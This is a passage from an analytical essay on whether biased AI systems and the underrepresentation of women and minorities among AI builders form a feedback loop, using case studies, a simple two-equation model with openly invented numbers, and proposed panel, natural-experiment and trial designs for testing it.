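Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020 is the best-known departure over AI's harms. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team and had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models, including their tendency to absorb bias from their training text. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions.

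Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation, effective immediately. It also objected to an email in which she had told colleagues that the company's diversity efforts were failing. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said the paper ignored relevant research and that she had submitted it for internal review only a day before its deadline. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Thousands of employees and outside academics signed a letter of protest. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had led some employees to question their place at the company.

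Two engineers resigned in protest over Gebru's departure. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying that she had moved confidential files outside the company. Mitchell had been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

The case shows that a dispute about biased systems can end with a black woman leaving a leading AI company. It is weaker evidence that model bias drives women or minorities out of AI, because the dispute was also about who controls publication and how Google treated its staff. A company with less biased models could have had the same dispute. Gebru also stayed in the field and founded a research institute a year later, so her departure from Google did not reduce the number of black women working on AI. Google did lose a critic with influence over its models, which might matter for the first link.

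Biased systems can also draw people into AI work. Joy Buolamwini turned to auditing after face-detection software failed to detect her face, and *Gender Shades* helped create a field in which other people now work. Nobody has counted how many people biased AI has drawn into AI work or driven out of it.

Some technology workers leave their jobs over products they consider harmful. Catherine Miller and Rachel Coldicutt surveyed British technology workers for *People, Power and Technology: The Tech Workers' View* (2019). Of those working in AI, 59% had seen decisions about a product that they thought could harm people or society, and 27% of that group, or about one in six of all the AI workers surveyed, had left their jobs as a result. The harms could include addiction, insecurity or job losses as well as bias. The headline figures do not separate women from men, and if both leave at the same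 rate, their shares of the workforce stay the same.

The Kapor Center's *Tech Leavers Study* (2017) does compare groups. It surveyed about 2,000 Americans who had recently chosen to leave a technology job, and 37% called unfair treatment a major reason. Experiences of unfairness varied by race and gender, but the unfairness came from managers and colleagues, not from the company's products. Neither survey can show whether biased AI makes women or minorities more likely than others to leave.

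AI might also affect who stays by helping companies decide whom to lay off. Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company in July 2026, as Ortutay and Olson reported in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (2026). They allege that Meta used AI systems and measures of computer activity to choose people for layoffs without accounting for medical or family leave. Someone on maternity leave would score badly on such measures because she types nothing. Of the 13 plaintiffs who had taken leave for pregnancy, parenthood or caregiving, nine were women. Meta says that people, not AI, made the decisions. Sellers reported in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (2026) that a judge declined to block the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case.

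If the allegation is true, a biased system affected who works at an AI company more directly than any system in the advertising or career-advice studies. But 26 people out of about 8,000 chosen for layoffs can't show whether women lost their jobs at a higher rate, and the plaintiffs are anonymous, so it isn't clear how many built AI. Comparing the women and men on Meta's AI teams before and after the cuts, using the company's records, could settle both points.

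## If both links hold, how much would they amplify underrepresentation?

Even if both links are real, they may not amplify underrepresentation by much. In the example below, the loop makes the long-run effect of a change in recruitment a third larger. The example uses invented numbers because nobody has measured both links for the same group and the same bias. The algebra shows which quantities matter and how large they would have to be for the imbalance to grow without limit.

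### Two equations

Let *x* be a group's share among builders and *b* the bias against it. To make *b* concrete, suppose that AI tools screen applicants for AI jobs, and that *b* is the gap between the group's pass rate and everyone else's. Each step *t* is one year. The first link is

*b*(*t*) = *B* − *a*·*x*(*t*)

where *B* is the bias the tools would have if no builder came from the group, and *a* is how fast the bias falls as the group's share rises. The return link is

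*x*(*t*+1) = *s* + *k*·*x*(*t*) − *g*·*b*(*t*)

where *k* is persistence, the part of this year's share that carries over to the next, and *g* is how much share the group loses for each unit of bias. Everything else that brings the group into AI work, from school teaching to pay, goes into the inflow *s*. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

*x*(*t*+1) = *s* − *gB* + (*k* + *ag*)·*x*(*t*).

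The product *ag* is the loop strength. It is zero if either link is absent.

Take *k* = 0.8, *a* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.1. These are roughly the values for a workforce in which newcomers fill a fifth of the jobs each year. A 10-point rise in the group's share cuts the bias by 5 points, and 10 points of bias cut next year's share by 1 point. The loop strength is 0.05. The share stops changing when it reaches

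(*s* − *gB*) / (1 − *k* − *ag*).

A lasting rise of 0.01 in *s* therefore raises the share by 0.01/0.15, or about 6.7 percentage points, in the long run. With no loop, it would raise the share by 0.01/0.2, or 5 points. (A rise of 0.01 in *s* is larger than it looks. Newcomers fill only a fifth of the jobs, so it means raising the group's share of newcomers by 5 points.)

| Years after the rise in *s* | Gain with the loop | Gain without it |
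|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 3.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 4.5 points |
| Long run | 6.7 points | 5.0 points |

The loop makes hardly any difference in the first five years.

Both links are probably too strong in this example. For *g* to be 0.1, screening tools across the industry would have to pass about 37.5% of the group's applicants and 50% of other applicants. Audits of recent language models have found much smaller gaps, often in women's favour. For *a*, the experiment that trained chatbots on women's or men's ratings found a difference of 3.4 percentage points in toxicity. That is a different measure of bias, but if *a* were 0.034, the long-run gain would be 5.1 points instead of 5.

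### The same share with and without a loop

If *B* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.0625, the group's share settles at 25% and the bias at 12.5 points. In another industry, *a* could be zero, so the bias would stay at 12.5 points whoever the builders are. With the same *s*, *k* and *g*, the group's share there would also settle at 25%.

Bias lowers the group's share in both industries from the roughly 31% it would otherwise be. Only one industry has a loop, and you couldn't tell which from data on their staff and tools at a single point in time. If *s* rises by 0.01, however, the share reaches 31.7% in the industry with the loop and 30% in the other.

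If equal representation is 50%, bias accounts for about 6 of the 25 missing points. The other 19 come from *s*, so a company that removed all bias from its tools would still have most of its imbalance. That split depends on the invented numbers, but a loop could well exist and still be a minor cause of underrepresentation.

The loop also amplifies improvement. A recruitment drive achieves more with the loop than without it, just as a cut in recruitment does more damage. But most of the gain fades if the drive ends. If *s* rises by 0.01 for ten years and then returns to its old level, the group gains 5.4 points but keeps only 1.1 of them after another ten years.

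### What runaway change would take

The imbalance would keep growing only if *k* + *ag* exceeded 1. With *k* at 0.8, the loop strength, *ag*, would have to exceed 0.2, four times its value in the example. If *a* stayed at 0.5, *g* would have to exceed 0.4, and 10 points of bias would cut the group's share of newcomers by more than 20 points. No effect in the hiring studies is close to that large. Even if the imbalance did keep growing, it could grow slowly. At a loop strength of 0.25, a 1-point change would grow by 5% a year and take about 14 years to double. The straight-line equations would stop applying at some point, because a share can't fall below zero or rise above 100%.

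Other writers make runaway loops seem more likely than this analysis does. Bohdal and colleagues assume that the multiplier in their toy model of compounding bias is typically above 1, because AI models have exaggerated the biases in their training data. The corresponding multiplier here is 0.85. A model can exaggerate the bias in its data and still change who builds the next model far too little to raise that figure above 1. Positive feedback does not guarantee instability even in linear systems, the one case where Pagan and colleagues write that it does. The two equations here are linear and their feedback is positive, yet the share still settles.

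The return link could also have the opposite sign. Bias drew Joy Buolamwini into auditing AI systems. If it drew in more members of a group than it kept out, *g* would be negative. With *g* at −0.1, the same rise in *s* would produce a gain of 4 points instead of 5, so the loop would dampen change.

Real systems have many biases, so the loop strength is the sum of *ag* over all of them. If the biases that builders influence don't keep anyone out of AI work, every product *ag* is zero. Multiplying an average *a* from one set of studies by an average *g* from another would then wrongly suggest that a loop exists.

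### Users who leave

Most published models of similar loops concern people other than AI builders. The best known, in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), describes a service that keeps retraining on its current users' data. Users are more likely to leave if the service makes more errors for them, while new users arrive at a constant rate. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a group with fewer users counts for less. The service gets worse for that group, and more of its members leave.

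Such a service can start out fair and become unfair. In one simulation, two groups of equal size began with similar accuracy, and chance left one with slightly less data. In most runs, one group was losing accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds.

The paper's condition for instability has the same form as *ag* > 1 − *k*, with the loop strength in place of *ag* and the proportion of users who leave each round in place of 1 − *k*. The loop strength is how much the mix of users affects each group's error, multiplied by how much error affects leaving. In the paper's simplest example, 63% of users leave each round and the loop strength is 0.74. Because 0.74 is greater than 0.63, any small imbalance grows.

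Hashimoto and colleagues also asked 1,000 online workers to copy tweets using autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of tweets by African Americans and white Americans. The workers said whether they would keep using the system, and the researchers used their answers to simulate users leaving. Nobody actually left. The researchers also assigned the tweets, so the workers weren't necessarily writing in their own dialect.

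The model differs greatly from the AI workforce because the same engineers could run the service throughout, and people can give up an autocomplete system far more easily than a career. One of its lessons may still apply. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can improve as the badly served group shrinks, because that group counts for less in the average. Similarly, a company's average staff satisfaction could rise because its unhappiest employees had left.

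### People who don't train or apply

*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) models hiring and investment in skills. Two groups have the same range of ability but different reputations, where a group's reputation is the proportion of its members who do well in skilled jobs. Members of the group with the worse reputation have fewer resources, so skills are harder for them to acquire. Fewer of them qualify, which keeps the reputation low. The groups can stay unequal even if employers ignore group membership and judge everyone by their skills.

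Hu and Chen then added a rule that employers filling entry-level jobs must hire from both groups in proportion to their numbers. Employers filling later jobs could hire on individual records. Under this rule the two groups' reputations converge. Employers would then hire proportionally even without the rule, so it could end. When skilled workers are in short supply, the equal outcome leaves nobody worse off than group-blind hiring does.

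In the two-equation model, by contrast, the benefit of a temporary push fades. The models differ because Hu and Chen's market can settle into more than one state, so a push that lasts long enough can move it permanently from an unequal state to an equal one. Which model fits AI may matter more for policy than the exact loop strength. Hu and Chen's work can't answer that question, because they proved theorems without fitting their model to any real labour market, and the model contains no AI system whose bias depends on who built it.

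Clifton, Hill and colleagues (2019) did use data in *Mathematical model of gender bias and homophily in professional hierarchies*. In their model, people are less likely to seek promotion when few people at the next level share their gender, which the paper calls homophily. The people who decide on promotions may also favour men or women. With bias against women but no homophily, women's share settles below half and is lower at each higher rank. Without bias, weak homophily does no lasting harm, moderate homophily makes women's share rise and fall indefinitely, and strong homophily leaves the profession nearly all male or nearly all female, depending on where it started.

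They fitted the model to 16 professions. Academic computer science, the closest to AI, had a bias of 0.489, where 0.5 is neutral and lower values favour men. Its homophily was 4.49, and in the model, equal representation was more than 200 years away, if it ever came. With these values, if women hold 40% of the posts at one rank and 20% at the rank above, homophily would reduce them to 21.4% of the applicants for promotion, and bias would then reduce them to 20.6% of those promoted. Almost all of the drop comes from homophily, yet the paper's discussion lists computer science among the fields with apparently strong bias against women.

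The forecasts deserve little trust. The same model predicts that the top rank of engineering practice will come close to equality by 2027, while the bottom rank will take more than 200 years from 2018. Clifton and colleagues had to guess how quickly people leave each rank, and they acknowledge that a small change in the bias value can change the predicted wait from a few years to forever. They also inferred homophily from women's shares over time, without data on who applied.

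No AI system appears in this model either, but homophily would change the effect of an AI loop because it raises *k*. Suppose homophily alone raises a group's share of newcomers by half a point for each extra point of its existing share. That raises *k* from 0.8 to 0.9. A loop strength of 0.05 then doubles the effect of a change in *s* instead of increasing it by a third, and the threshold for runaway change falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Biased AI would therefore do the most damage in a profession whose imbalance was already close to sustaining itself.

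### Has anyone modelled the whole loop?

Two newer models come closer, but each leaves out a link. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) assumes that new hires later join the hiring committee, which overrates candidates who resemble its members. Bias therefore depends directly on a group's share, as in the first link. In the paper's simulations, standard learning methods often settled on hiring mostly from the less able of two groups, sometimes even when the more able group started with more members. Hiring from each group in turn until the evidence was clear worked much better. However, the model covers only bias in the committee's judgement, not bias in anything the company builds.

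Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement*, modeled several institutions choosing from one pool of applicants. When the institutions admit more people from a minority group, more people from that group apply in the next round. If both groups have the same spread of scores, the minority's share rises to whatever target the institutions have set. But if only some of those admitted act as role models, institutions that don't coordinate can drive the minority's share of applicants down, even though each is trying to raise it. AI companies competing for the same few graduates might have this problem. However, the model takes applicants' scores as given, so it leaves out any effect of an institution's makeup on how a scoring system treats people.

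None of these models includes both links, where the makeup of an AI team changes a system's bias and that bias then changes the makeup of the next team. *Bridging the Divide* (2025) asserts that men's dominance of AI "contributes to a feedback loop" that perpetuates gender bias, but it doesn't estimate *a* or *g*. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) notes a lack of research on how inequality in the AI workforce may reinforce bias.

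### What could weaken the loop

Outside audits can reduce bias without any change in staff, as *Gender Shades* did. In the two-equation model, an audit could lower *B* and leave the loop in place. Lowering *B* by 0.05 would raise the group's share by 3.3 points in the long run. Alternatively, regular audits could hold the bias at a fixed level whoever the builders were, which would make *a* zero and end the loop. Holding the bias 5 points below its current level would raise the share by 2.5 points. This gain is smaller because the loop no longer amplifies it, but a later fall in recruitment would also lower the share by less.

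Corrective training might weaken the first link too. Hashimoto and colleagues propose a method that gives extra weight to the examples with the largest errors, so developers don't need to know which groups their users belong to. It kept accuracy at about 80% in the simulation where ordinary training failed. Among workers copying African Americans' tweets, it raised the proportion who would keep using autocomplete from 70% to 85%. How well a model trained this way serves a group might depend less on whether a builder notices that the group is missing. But builders still have to choose the method, and Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions. Hiring decisions are presumably high-stakes too.

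A correction also has to address whatever is keeping people out. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) compares four common fairness rules and finds that a rule keeps a group represented only if it matches the reason members leave. In one of its models, none of the four rules worked. Making face recognition equally accurate for everyone won't keep women in AI jobs if they are leaving over pay.

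Common fairness rules can also fail in hiring. In simulations in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), requiring a screening tool to shortlist women in proportion to their applications reduced the number of women hired, because women had previously been more likely than men to make the shortlist. Designing the tool to complement the hiring manager's criteria, instead of repeating them, added more women with little loss of quality. In further simulations, even the program in *Hiring as Exploration* that favoured unfamiliar applicants selected far fewer minority applicants once it learned that their quality had fallen. If Hu and Chen are right that a poor reputation discourages people from acquiring skills, such a program might strengthen the loop just when the group most needed help.

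### What could strengthen it

The return link would be stronger if many employers used the same biased tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. About 26% of applications from black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the screening disadvantaged their group enough to count as adverse impact under American standards. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce.

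If ten employers use independent tools, someone with an even chance of rejection by each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rejected by all ten. If all ten relied on the same score, the chance would be 1 in 2. A shared tool can therefore shut a person out of a whole field when separate tools would only have delayed them. One correction by the vendor would also reach every employer. The data cover all positions, not AI jobs in particular. Asian Americans are not scarce in AI, so adverse impact somewhere in the labour market does not necessarily lead to underrepresentation among AI builders.

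AI's growing share of development work could push the loop strength either way. If people make fewer of the choices that shape a model, *a* should fall. But if older models help to build newer ones, bias may pass from one generation to the next. Suppose a fraction *c* of last year's bias carries over, so that

*b*(*t*) = *B* − *a*·*x*(*t*) + *c*·*b*(*t*−1).

The long-run loop strength is then *ag*/(1 − *c*). If automation halved *a* to 0.25 but half of each model's bias passed to its successor (*c* = 0.5), the loop strength would still be 0.05. The longer-lasting effects of each human decision would offset the drop in how many decisions people make.

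Automation might also reduce hiring, but that would make the loop more powerful only if bias drove out people who already had jobs as well as affecting who gets hired. The evidence for that is thinner than the evidence on hiring. If bias affects only hiring, then halving the number of people companies hire each year would raise *k* from 0.8 to 0.9 but also halve *g*. The loop would still enlarge the long-run effect of a change in recruits' makeup by a third, and that effect would take about twice as long to arrive.

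## How could the loop be tested over time?

Nobody appears to have published a plan to test the whole loop over time, although some researchers have proposed work on parts of it. *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* ends with plans to study gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation and neurodivergence, but not to follow teams from year to year. Vlasceanu and Amodio proposed a cycle between society and search engines, but each of their experiments on people lasted one session. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga want researchers to say exactly how they expect diversity to help before they design an experiment. Panel studies, natural experiments and randomised trials are standard methods that could fill the gap if adapted to this question.

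### Following developers for years

Researchers could test the loop with a panel study, which would measure the same developers repeatedly. Each year, they would record the makeup of each developer's teams and run the same bias audit on its newest system. They would then check whether team makeup predicts later changes in bias, and whether bias predicts later changes in team makeup.

The usual tool is the cross-lagged panel model, which Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, explains in general terms. If *x* is women's share of a developer's builders and *b* is its systems' bias against women, the model is

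*b*(*t*) = *α*₁ + *β*₁·*b*(*t*−1) + *γ*₁·*x*(*t*−1) + error

*x*(*t*) = *α*₂ + *β*₂·*x*(*t*−1) + *γ*₂·*b*(*t*−1) + error

The *α* terms are constants, and the *β* terms measure how much each quantity persists from one year to the next. The first link is *γ*₁ and the return link is *γ*₂. If the loop exists, both should be negative, meaning that more women would be followed by less bias, and more bias would be followed by fewer women.

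A common cause can produce the same result as a loop. *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) showed that lasting differences between the units studied can produce false effects in the model or give real ones the wrong sign.

Suppose that women's share and bias have no effect on each other, but some companies have a lasting culture that both attracts women and encourages careful testing. Lasting differences between companies account for half the variation in women's share and half the variation in bias, and the two sets of lasting differences have a correlation of −0.8. The rest of the variation is random from year to year. The cross-lagged model would estimate both *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ at about −0.24, measured in standard deviations, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that there is a feedback loop. One year's bias score only roughly reflects a company's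 culture, so controlling for it leaves some of the culture's influence, which the model attributes to women's share.

This mistake seems to be common. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* applied the model to randomly chosen pairs of moderately correlated variables from a large long-running survey and found significant "causal effects" in 98% of the pairs. The model can also miss or understate real effects, according to simulations in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*.

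Hamaker and colleagues' alternative gives each developer its own lasting level of *x* and *b*, and applies the two equations only to departures from those levels. This tests whether a developer that has more women than it usually does later produces less biased systems than it usually does. The test requires at least three rounds of measurement, but in a review of 270 studies of two-way effects that Usami cites, 39% of the studies had only two.

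The choice of model can change the answer. Usami applied both models to six rounds of data on how much smoking 4,671 adolescents in Minnesota saw in films and how much they smoked. The two models' estimated effects differed in size, statistical significance and even sign. The return link involves a similar question about whether what young people see on a screen changes what they do.

The newer model removes only differences that stay constant. If a new chief executive recruits more women and also pays for better testing, bias will fall after women's share rises, even if the women did not cause the drop. Researchers could check for this by auditing a bias that the new recruits have no special reason to notice, such as bias against older people. If that bias falls just as much, better management is a more likely explanation than the recruitment of women.

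Researchers also disagree about whether to remove the lasting differences at all. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, notes that defenders of the older model think many theories are about longer-lasting differences. The loop may be one of them. If a company is male-dominated and builds biased systems because the loop has operated there for twenty years, subtracting its lasting levels of both would discard much of the evidence. Rohrer and Murayama (2023) recommend defining the effect to be studied before choosing the statistical model. For the first link, that effect might be how much the bias of a company's next system would change if women's share of the people choosing its data rose by 10 percentage points.

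Comparing developers is a better test of the first link than of the return link. It could detect the effect of a company's hiring tool on its own recruits. But stereotyped pictures from one company's image generator might put girls off working for any AI company. Every developer would then recruit fewer women, and comparing developers would miss this effect. To study it, researchers would need to compare schools or countries where people use different AI systems.

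### Too few developers

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 85 independent developers. For a correlation of 0.1, it needs about 783. The standard approximation is

*n* = (2.80 / artanh *r*)² + 3

where *n* is the number of developers, *r* is the correlation and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which leaves small correlations almost unchanged. Halving a small correlation therefore roughly quadruples the sample.

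Only a handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose models, so a study comparing them would have a small sample. With 20 developers, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation were at least about 0.59. With 10, the correlation would have to be at least about 0.79. Counting models instead of companies doesn't solve the problem, because models from the same company share staff, data and methods, so they aren't independent. Products that different firms build on the same downloadable model aren't independent either.

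Repeating the audit over more years adds less information than the number of scores suggests. Suppose ten developers take the audit every year for five years, and their scores in any two years have a correlation of 0.8. The 50 scores then contain about as much information on how developers differ as 12 independent scores would. Extra years are more useful for studying how each developer changes, but a workforce's makeup usually changes slowly, so there may be little change to study.

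Noise in the audit would increase the number of developers the study needs. When Vlasceanu and Amodio repeated their Google search, the two sets of results correlated at only 0.60 across the 30 countries that both covered. Some of the difference may reflect real changes in Google's results. But if an AI audit were that noisy, a true correlation of 0.3 would look like 0.23, and the study would need over 140 developers instead of 85. Running the audit many times and averaging the scores would reduce the noise at little expense.

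Face recognition may be the best place to start. NIST's 2019 test covered 99 developers, just enough to detect a correlation of 0.3, and some companies have submitted new versions for years, so half of the panel data already exists. Researchers could estimate the makeup of each company's engineering staff from professional profiles and add it to NIST's results. That would test only the first link, because there is little reason to think errors in matching faces affect who becomes an engineer.

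### What to measure, and when

A single "diversity score" could hide the effect that researchers are looking for. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe several concepts of diversity, which can rank the same teams differently. A team with 30% women and a team with 70% women score the same on an egalitarian measure, which rewards an even balance. The 30% team scores higher on a representative measure, which compares a team with a chosen population, if that population is American computing graduates. The 70% team scores higher on a normic measure, which is based on how far a team departs from the historically dominant group.

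Recording each group's share of a team would let researchers test two explanations of the first link. If women notice bias against women that men miss, an all-women team should catch at least as much of it as a mixed team. If the benefit instead comes from colleagues checking one another's work because they expect to disagree, it should be greatest in mixed teams and smaller in teams made up almost entirely of women.

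The audit should stay the same from year to year, because otherwise a change in the test could look like a change in the system. Researchers should keep part of it secret so that companies can't train their systems to pass. They should also record which group each bias favours, since several recent hiring models have favoured women.

| | First link | Return link |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cause | Each group's share of the people who choose goals, data, labelling instructions and tests | Bias in hiring scores, career advice and pictures of AI workers |
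| Outcome | The next system's audit score | Applications, hires and departures in AI jobs; students' choice of course |
| Time between them | One release cycle | Months for hiring; about a year for choice of course; five years or more for jobs |
| Common causes to control for | Training data, customers, budget, law, the model a product is built on | Pay, vacancies, layoffs, recruitment drives, supply of graduates |

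Usami notes that the size of a cross-lagged effect depends on the time between measurements. Researchers who compared only consecutive years of a yearly panel could detect the effect of a hiring tool but would miss the effect of career advice on a sixteen-year-old, who might not start an AI job until 22 or later.

### Two policy changes in one year

A natural experiment uses a sudden change that researchers did not arrange. Two such changes in 2025 might help test the loop. Several technology companies cut back their diversity programmes, which could change who builds AI, and the US government ordered its agencies to avoid "woke AI", which could change what AI systems produce.

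The end of the diversity programmes could help test the first link. Researchers would compare the change in bias at companies that ended their programmes with the change at companies that kept them. If bias rose by 3 points in the first group and by 1 point in the second, the estimated effect would be 2 points. This assumes that bias would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which researchers could partly check by comparing how bias changed in each group before 2025.

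The effect on the makeup of the workforce may be too small and slow to be useful for testing the loop. If newcomers filled a fifth of a company's jobs each year, and women's share of those newcomers fell from 30% to 25%, women's share of the whole workforce would fall by only 1 percentage point after one year and 3.4 points after five. Companies have also stopped publishing the diversity reports that would show part of this change.

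Ending a programme can also affect bias without changing who works at the company. The staff who remain may be less willing to complain about a biased model, or the company may cut its fairness testing at the same time. If bias jumps within weeks, a change in the makeup of the staff is unlikely to be the reason. A gradual rise as new recruits arrive would fit the first link better.

President Trump signed the government's order, Executive Order 14319, on 23 July 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws, explains that any language models agencies buy must follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs.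 Exceptions are possible for national security systems.

The order applies to government purchases, but a company may well change its main model rather than maintain a separate one for the government. The order could therefore change the way widely used models portray or score women and minorities without any change in who builds them. Researchers could then test the return link by checking whether applications and hires changed after the outputs did.

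It is hard to say when any effect should begin. The White House budget office had 120 days to issue guidance, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures, according to PRIA's *White House Bans 'Woke AI' from Twisting Facts in Government Tools*. The Pentagon was still issuing guidance on the two principles in October 2026, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. A few weeks earlier, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, had issued a clause for AI contracts, according to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Companies may have changed their models as soon as the president signed the order, or waited until a contract required it. The staggered dates would be more useful for testing if different developers faced different deadlines,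 but the same developer can sell to several agencies.

The two policy changes also confound each other. If a company ended its diversity programme in early 2025 and its models changed in 2026, the cause could be the change in staff, the order or the political climate behind both. In principle, researchers could separate the effects by sorting companies into four groups. The figures here show increases in bias and are invented.

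| | Kept its programme | Ended its programme |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't sell AI to the government | 1 point | 2 points |
| Sells AI to the government | 4 points | 5 points |

In this example, ending a programme adds 1 point and selling to the government adds 3. In real data, there may be hardly any companies that kept a programme and sold AI to the government, because companies that depend on government contracts probably had more reason to end their programmes. The two effects might also not simply add up, since a company with fewer women on its staff might respond to the order differently.

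Earlier audits show how hard the results would be to interpret. Gao and colleagues found a preference for black names in an OpenAI model from 2024, but it had disappeared by 2026. Either the order or better training methods might have caused that change. If the order led companies to remove a preference for black or female applicants, measured bias would fall, but those groups' share of hires might fall too. People who believe the loop exists usually expect less biased AI to raise that share.

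An update to hiring software would be a cleaner test of the return link. When a vendor updates a screening tool that many employers use, the new scores take effect on a known date. Researchers could measure women's share of hires for AI jobs before and after that date, and compare the change with the change at employers that use a different vendor. They would still have to check that the employers using the updated tool didn't change their recruitment in other ways at the same time.

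### Mixed teams and real students

Researchers could avoid much of this confounding by randomly assigning builders to teams. Cowgill and colleagues had engineers work alone on a task with data they did not choose, so a better trial would let teams choose their own data, goals and tests. The teams might build a careers adviser for school students, because its output could affect who studies computing. Some teams would be all men, some all women and some mixed. Without the all-women teams, researchers could not tell whether an improvement came from having women on a team or from having a mixture. The teams should also be allowed to use AI coding tools, since banning the tools would exaggerate how many choices people now make.

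Magalhães and colleagues could not control how many pairs of each kind they had, because they asked about backgrounds only after the task. They argue that asking about sexual orientation in advance would have been ethically and practically difficult. Asking about gender is usually easier.

The trial would have to be large. The roughly 400 engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' study would form only 100 teams of four. Comparing 50 of those teams with the other 50 would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in bias of about 0.56 standard deviations. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 1,600 engineers, and adding a third kind of team would take more.

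In the second stage, researchers would randomly assign school classes to use different teams' careers advisers, then record what the students went on to study. A French trial, reported in *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?* (Breda, Grenet and colleagues, 2023), shows that this stage is feasible. It involved 19,451 students in grades 10 and 12 at 98 high schools in the Paris region. The researchers randomly chose about half of the classes to receive a one-hour visit from one of 56 women with scientific careers. Of the 56, 35 worked for the cosmetics company L'Oréal, whose foundation ran the programme, and 21 were young researchers.

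Breda and colleagues surveyed the students one to six months later. They also used official records to see what the students studied the following year, so the main result didn't depend on the students' stated plans. These are the results for girls in grade 12, all of whom were already specialising in science.

| Programme entered the following year | Girls without a visit | Effect of a visit |
|---|---|---|
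| Any science, technology, engineering or maths programme | 28.9% | +2.0 points (not statistically significant) |
| Selective programmes in these subjects | 11.0% | +3.1 points |
| Male-dominated programmes (maths, physics, computing and engineering) | 16.6% | +3.4 points |

The last two categories overlap, so their effects can't be added. The gains came mostly from girls who were already good at maths, and amounted to about one girl for every two classes. Visits had no detectable effect on grade 10 students' choice of subjects. The effects on boys in grade 12 were small and not statistically significant, but the trial could not rule out that boys and girls responded equally.

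The survey shows why tests should measure choices as well as beliefs. The visits made students 12 to 17 percentage points more likely to say that men outnumber women in science jobs, and 4 to 10 points more likely to agree that women don't really like science. Yet more girls in grade 12 entered male-dominated programmes, even though both changes might have been expected to discourage them. The visits also improved students' views of scientific careers, which may have mattered more. Most experiments on AI-generated pictures have measured only beliefs or feelings, so inferences from them about careers could be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

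The French trial by Breda and colleagues tested conversations with real women, not the output of AI systems, so it isn't evidence for the return link. An AI careers adviser that gave slightly less stereotyped answers would probably have a much smaller effect. A trial would need about 22,000 girls in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-percentage-point rise in the share entering male-dominated programmes, and more to account for similarities between classmates. The French trial included 2,827 girls in grade 12 altogether.

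Testing both stages together would be even harder. Suppose mixed teams reduce bias by 0.3 standard deviations, and reducing bias by one standard deviation raises enrolment by 1 point. Switching from a uniform team's system to a mixed team's would then raise enrolment by only 0.3 points, and the trial would need over 200,000 girls in each group to detect this.

A more practical test would compare the teams' most and least biased systems in schools, then multiply the effect of team makeup on bias by the effect of bias on students. This assumes that a small reduction in bias has a proportionally small effect. But because the schools would use systems the teams had built, both estimates would concern the same bias, which is not true of any existing pair of studies.

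Giving students deliberately stereotyped advice just before an important choice would be hard to justify. Researchers could instead compare a product that schools already use with a less biased version, so that no student received worse advice than usual. Students who enrol may not go on to build AI, so the researchers would also need permission to follow the students' records into their first jobs, at least five years later.

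### Results that would count against the loop

Researchers should decide in advance how small an effect would count against the loop. A small study that finds no effect isn't enough. If four-fifths of a workforce stays from one year to the next, a loop strength below about 0.018 would increase the long-run effect of a change in recruitment by less than a tenth. An estimate whose whole margin of error lay below that limit would be good evidence that any loop is too weak to matter much.

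A large trial could also provide evidence against one link in the loop if it found that different teams' systems were almost equally biased, or that a much less biased adviser didn't change students' choices. Finding no effect in schools wouldn't by itself rule out the loop, since bias might work mainly through hiring.

The order of events could also count against the loop. If companies' systems repeatedly became less biased before their staff became more diverse, the changes in staff could not have caused those reductions in bias. That pattern would still be compatible with the return link, from biased systems to underrepresentation. Evidence that bias draws more women into AI work than it keeps out would also count against the loop.

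### Private data and missing data

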